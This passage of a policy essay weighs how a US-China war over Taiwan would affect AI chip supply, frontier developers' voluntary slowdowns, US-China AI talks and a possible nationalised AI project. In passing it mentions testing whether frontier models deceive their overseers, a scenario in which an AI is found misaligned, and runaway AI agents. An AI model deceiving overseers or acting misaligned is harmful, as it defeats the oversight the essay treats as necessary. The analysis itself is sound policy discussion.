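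China's position resembles that of the United States in 1940 more than that of the United States today. The contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) worked because scientists remained free to choose their methods. China steers research through a similar bargain, but its government has much stronger powers to enforce it. In a long war the government would be more tempted to use those powers, and Chinese researchers would find it much harder to refuse than Google's staff did.

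China's chip supply would limit what mobilization could achieve. Chinese developers depend partly on foreign chips, including Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and a war would end this access almost immediately. The US Commerce Department tightened the rules on such rentals on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind". Bessent had an interest in claiming that American controls work, but Chinese executives have complained too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, delayed a model because it lacked computing power.

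Chip factories in mainland China would probably keep working during a war over Taiwan unless the United States bombed them or cut off their imported equipment. American developers would begin with far more compute but would lose a larger part of their future supply. Which side ended up with more compute would depend on how fast factories in Arizona and mainland China could grow, and a few well-aimed attacks on either could change the outcome.

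Chinese laboratories also depend on American research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American laboratories, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following includes training on the output of American models, copying methods that others have already shown to work, and stealing secrets. Wartime secrecy would reduce the legal kinds of following and make China rely more on spies. The estimate is rough, because a laboratory that learned from a competitor's paper might have had the same idea a few months later.

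Chinese commanders want obedient AI as much as American ones do. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese policy calls for military AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable" and gives the state final authority. But the PLA also wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Los Alamos similarly changed its methods only after a second death.

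### Peacetime arrangements that a war would endanger

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It says every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

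Amodei announced practical steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to improve later models. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

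These commitments would be easy to drop. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent promises, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wants Congress to pass stricter laws, including an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more capable model to build its successor, and an agency that could block dangerous training. Congress had passed no such law when he wrote, and in a war it would probably exempt military work or postpone the law.

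Amodei also rejects a complete pause, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to make this worry manageable. Amodei's argument would become much more persuasive, however, once China was at war with the United States. thezvi also reports that the promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators has already weakened, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Classified work would give companies another reason to keep evaluators out.

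A war would put more pressure on some measures than on others. The 14-day wait restricts only the use of a new model in capabilities research, so Anthropic could keep the wait and still deliver the model to the military on time. A delay in training would be much harder to defend to a general who wanted the next model. The engineers who had moved to security work would probably stay there, since Chinese agents would be trying to steal the weights.

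The talks between governments are even more fragile. In September Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement came with a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. After the Shenzhen meeting Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, but VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this.

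China has broken off talks with the United States because of Taiwan before. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The dialogue on AI would probably stop when fighting began, or earlier. The incident channel, which was only weeks old in late 2026, would be most useful during a war, when a runaway AI agent could look like an attack. Diplomats might keep it open if they had already used it several times.

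### Would a chip shortage give alignment researchers time?

A chip shortage might help alignment researchers. It would slow developers, who improve their models partly by adding compute, while alignment researchers could go on studying existing models. This argument rests mainly on a premise from *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essays, that alignment falls behind when capabilities grow too fast and would benefit from more time. These works call for a deliberate slowdown and do not recommend war as a way to get one.

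When Anthropic postponed a large training run, it moved capabilities staff to alignment and security. A wartime chip shortage might lead other companies to do the same. It would postpone training runs at every developer at once, so no company would lose ground to its competitors by moving staff. Alignment researchers would also have a stable set of models to study, which matters because their methods often fail on the next generation.

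But Anthropic's managers chose the delay in order to improve safety and decided where the staff went. In a war, a capabilities researcher without chips could just as easily move to military work or to making models more efficient. The alignment team would be short of chips too. Some alignment research needs only a small model, but testing whether a frontier model deceives its overseers requires running that model, and the company could sell that computing time at wartime prices.

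Another weakness is that algorithms would keep improving. Capabilities researchers with little compute have a strong incentive to find methods that need less of it. When chips became plentiful again, developers could combine several years of algorithmic improvements with a sudden increase in compute, and capabilities might grow faster than they would have in peacetime. Alignment researchers would then lose some of the time they had gained during the shortage.

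*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* is the most detailed criticism of the argument. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The essay uses the companies and numbers of the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario's hopeful ending, the leading American developer, OpenBrain, finds that its AI is misaligned, and its lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is large enough for it to slow down and fix the problem. The essay argues that an invasion would use up that lead.

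It assumes that OpenBrain had about nine times as much compute as DeepCent in May 2025, that OpenBrain's grew 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold, and that an invasion would cut new American chips to between a twelfth and an eighteenth of their former flow. Each company also absorbs its domestic competitors, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. Progress then depends on how strongly research responds to compute:

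progress per month = compute^a

With *a* = 1, progress is proportional to compute. With *a* = ½, a company needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. If *a* = 1 and the invasion comes in November 2026, the two companies will have done the same total amount of computing by late 2028, and the American lead will be gone. If *a* = ½, the United States keeps its lead, but if China steals an advanced model, the lead shrinks to eight months, or to three if the invasion had come in March 2026.

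Neither invasion happened, but the calculation could be rerun for later dates. Its larger fault is that it cuts the growth of American compute but lets China's continue at fivefold a year, even though, according to the essay, both countries would have to rely on their own chips. By the essay's figures, OpenBrain would still have about five times as much compute as DeepCent on the day of a November invasion. If both then grew slowly, the United States would keep most of its advantage.

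ChinaTalk is more hopeful about the American lead. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States could slow its companies considerably without falling behind, since Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from. But its analysis covers a peacetime slowdown in which chips keep arriving, and a war would make all its numbers less certain.

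The United States would therefore probably keep some lead in AI after an invasion, but its government might not use it to make AI safer. The Manhattan Project did not slow down at the end of 1944, when its leaders had good evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb. A wartime president would more likely use the lead to win the war sooner than to give alignment researchers another six months.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

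In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028. Trump compared the ambition of his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission uses AI and government data to speed up science and does not take over frontier developers. According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn went further, mentioning "potential nationalization" of work on superintelligence.

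Supporters argue that one project could guard model weights better than several companies can, pool their chips and end the race between them. Ending the race should appeal to alignment researchers, because a developer with no domestic competitor has less reason to rush. A single project could also bring together the best alignment staff from every company and give them access to all the models.

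A chip freeze would strengthen the case for pooling, since merging companies would be the quickest way to build a larger computing cluster. If merging multiplied the leading developer's compute by 2.5, the figure assumed in the essay on Taiwan, the one-time gain would equal about nine months of growth at the earlier rate of 3.4-fold a year. The usable gain would be smaller, because the chips are in different data centres and their owners have contracts with other customers.

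Opponents doubt that a national project would calm the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argued that China would spy on such a project, sabotage it and perhaps attack its data centres rather than let the United States build a decisive weapon. In the 1940s, Germany and Japan could not reach Oak Ridge, and few people knew it existed. A project that used a large part of the country's electricity would be impossible to hide, and in a war over Taiwan the United States and China would already be attacking each other's networks.

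A takeover would also raise legal questions about compensation, liability, patents and antitrust that courts could not settle quickly, and frontier developers are tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products. Researchers could resign, and many are foreign citizens who could not get clearances. The Cairo Review predicts that the government will leave the companies in private hands and gradually take more control of their work through classified development, guaranteed access to models, priority claims on computing and secure facilities. A war over Taiwan would bring both military dependence on AI and a geopolitical shock, which the Cairo Review names among the triggers that could push Washington further.

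A single project would also concentrate power in whoever commanded it. Competing developers can check one another's claims, and a company can refuse a task, as Anthropic did. If a national project had the only frontier model, the president and a few officials would decide what the model should refuse, and its researchers who disagreed would have no competitor to join. Congress could require independent inspectors with access to the models, but it would have to do so when it created the project. Scientists who wanted civilian control of atomic energy in 1945 got it only after the bomb was finished and the war was over.
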